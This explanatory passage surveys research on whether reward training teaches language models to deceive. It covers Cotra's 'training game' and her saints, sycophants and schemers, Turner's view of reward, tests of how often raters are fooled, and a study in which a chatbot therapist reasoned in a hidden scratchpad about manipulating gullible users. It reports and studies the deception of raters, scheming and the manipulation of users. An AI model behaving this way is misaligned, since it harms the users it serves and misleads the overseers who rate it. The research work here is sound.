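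Such a model would understand its raters well, including their biases. Whenever the raters were wrong and the model had the right answer, the truth would get less reward than the answer they expected. Cotra gives the example of a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s. It might discover that the Earth orbits the sun, but it would probably get more reward by lying about it.

Cotra expects training to produce a model that makes its behaviour look as good as possible and knowingly ignores what people intended when that earns more reward, which she calls playing the training game. Straightforward honesty could at best earn the same reward, and only if the model never saw during training that deceiving raters would earn it more. More thoughtful raters would prevent some deceptions, but the model could look for others. Cotra worries most about how the strategy behind these deceptions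 would carry over to a setting where people had less control over the model.

Some people have replied to Cotra that honesty might be a simpler strategy for training to find, so a model could settle on it even if deception earned slightly more reward. Cotra is not convinced. She thinks it would be dangerous to rely on training being powerful enough to produce such a capable model but failing to find a strategy that consistently earns more reward.

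In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that training a model with reward does not necessarily make it pursue reward. He describes reward as a signal that changes the model, making certain actions more likely in certain situations. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may become better at recognising rubbish and more inclined to pick it up, without making reward its goal. By the same reasoning, approval could teach a language model to invent statistics without giving it the goal of winning approval.

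Turner considers the objection that training selects models that earn a lot of reward. He answers that it also selects for whatever goes along with reward, such as putting rubbish in the bin, so a model could come to pursue that instead of reward. He compares this with evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce creatures that pursue that goal above all else.

Turner has since narrowed his claims. He originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but removed this claim in November 2022 because it is "not true in general". He still holds that reward shapes how a model thinks. A note from 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which is often used for RLHF. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the writer Gwern that models do pursue reward under a broad range of training algorithms.

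Turner also says that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers normally use RLHF. This is a serious gap here because the model's pretraining data may include text about raters and rewards, and reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about them.

On both accounts, a model will write more persuasive wrong answers if they earn more reward than the alternatives, so a rising fooling rate doesn't show which account is right. It can test a premise of Cotra's argument, that raters make mistakes a model could exploit. The best evidence for this premise would be questions on which raters approve a wrong answer more often than the right one. If careful tests found few such questions, and persuasive wrong answers earned no more reward than plain ones, her argument would be weaker for those raters and tasks.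 The tests would not show whether a model understands its raters or what it would do with less supervision.

On Turner's account, the rates help identify which habits training is likely to strengthen. If raters approve wrong answers more often when the answers contain invented statistics, for example, training will tend to produce more invented statistics. The rates don't show whether the model has also acquired a goal that this habit serves.

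*Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us* describes Cotra's distinction between saints, which want to do what people really want, sycophants, which only want praise, and schemers, which don't care about either. She worries that all three could produce the same output during training and behave very differently afterwards. If their output were the same, their fooling rates would be too, so measuring the rate would not reveal which kind of model had been trained.

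Whether training rewards deception therefore depends partly on what deception means. Under the definition Lang and colleagues use, a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it intends to deceive. Approval rates aren't direct evidence of intent, but they can be evidence that training rewards deception in this sense, especially if researchers also check that the answers leave raters with false beliefs.

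Williams and colleagues looked for such evidence in the reasoning their chatbot therapist wrote in a scratchpad hidden from users. They compared its reasoning about a gullible and an independent version of the same user. The chatbot often expressed a willingness to manipulate the gullible version, but it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for that person's own good. In rare cases it stated a harmful aim without this excuse. Training had not rewarded the reasoning directly, but the reasoning still came to support the behaviour that had earned good ratings. Because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, the researchers drew no firm conclusion about whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.
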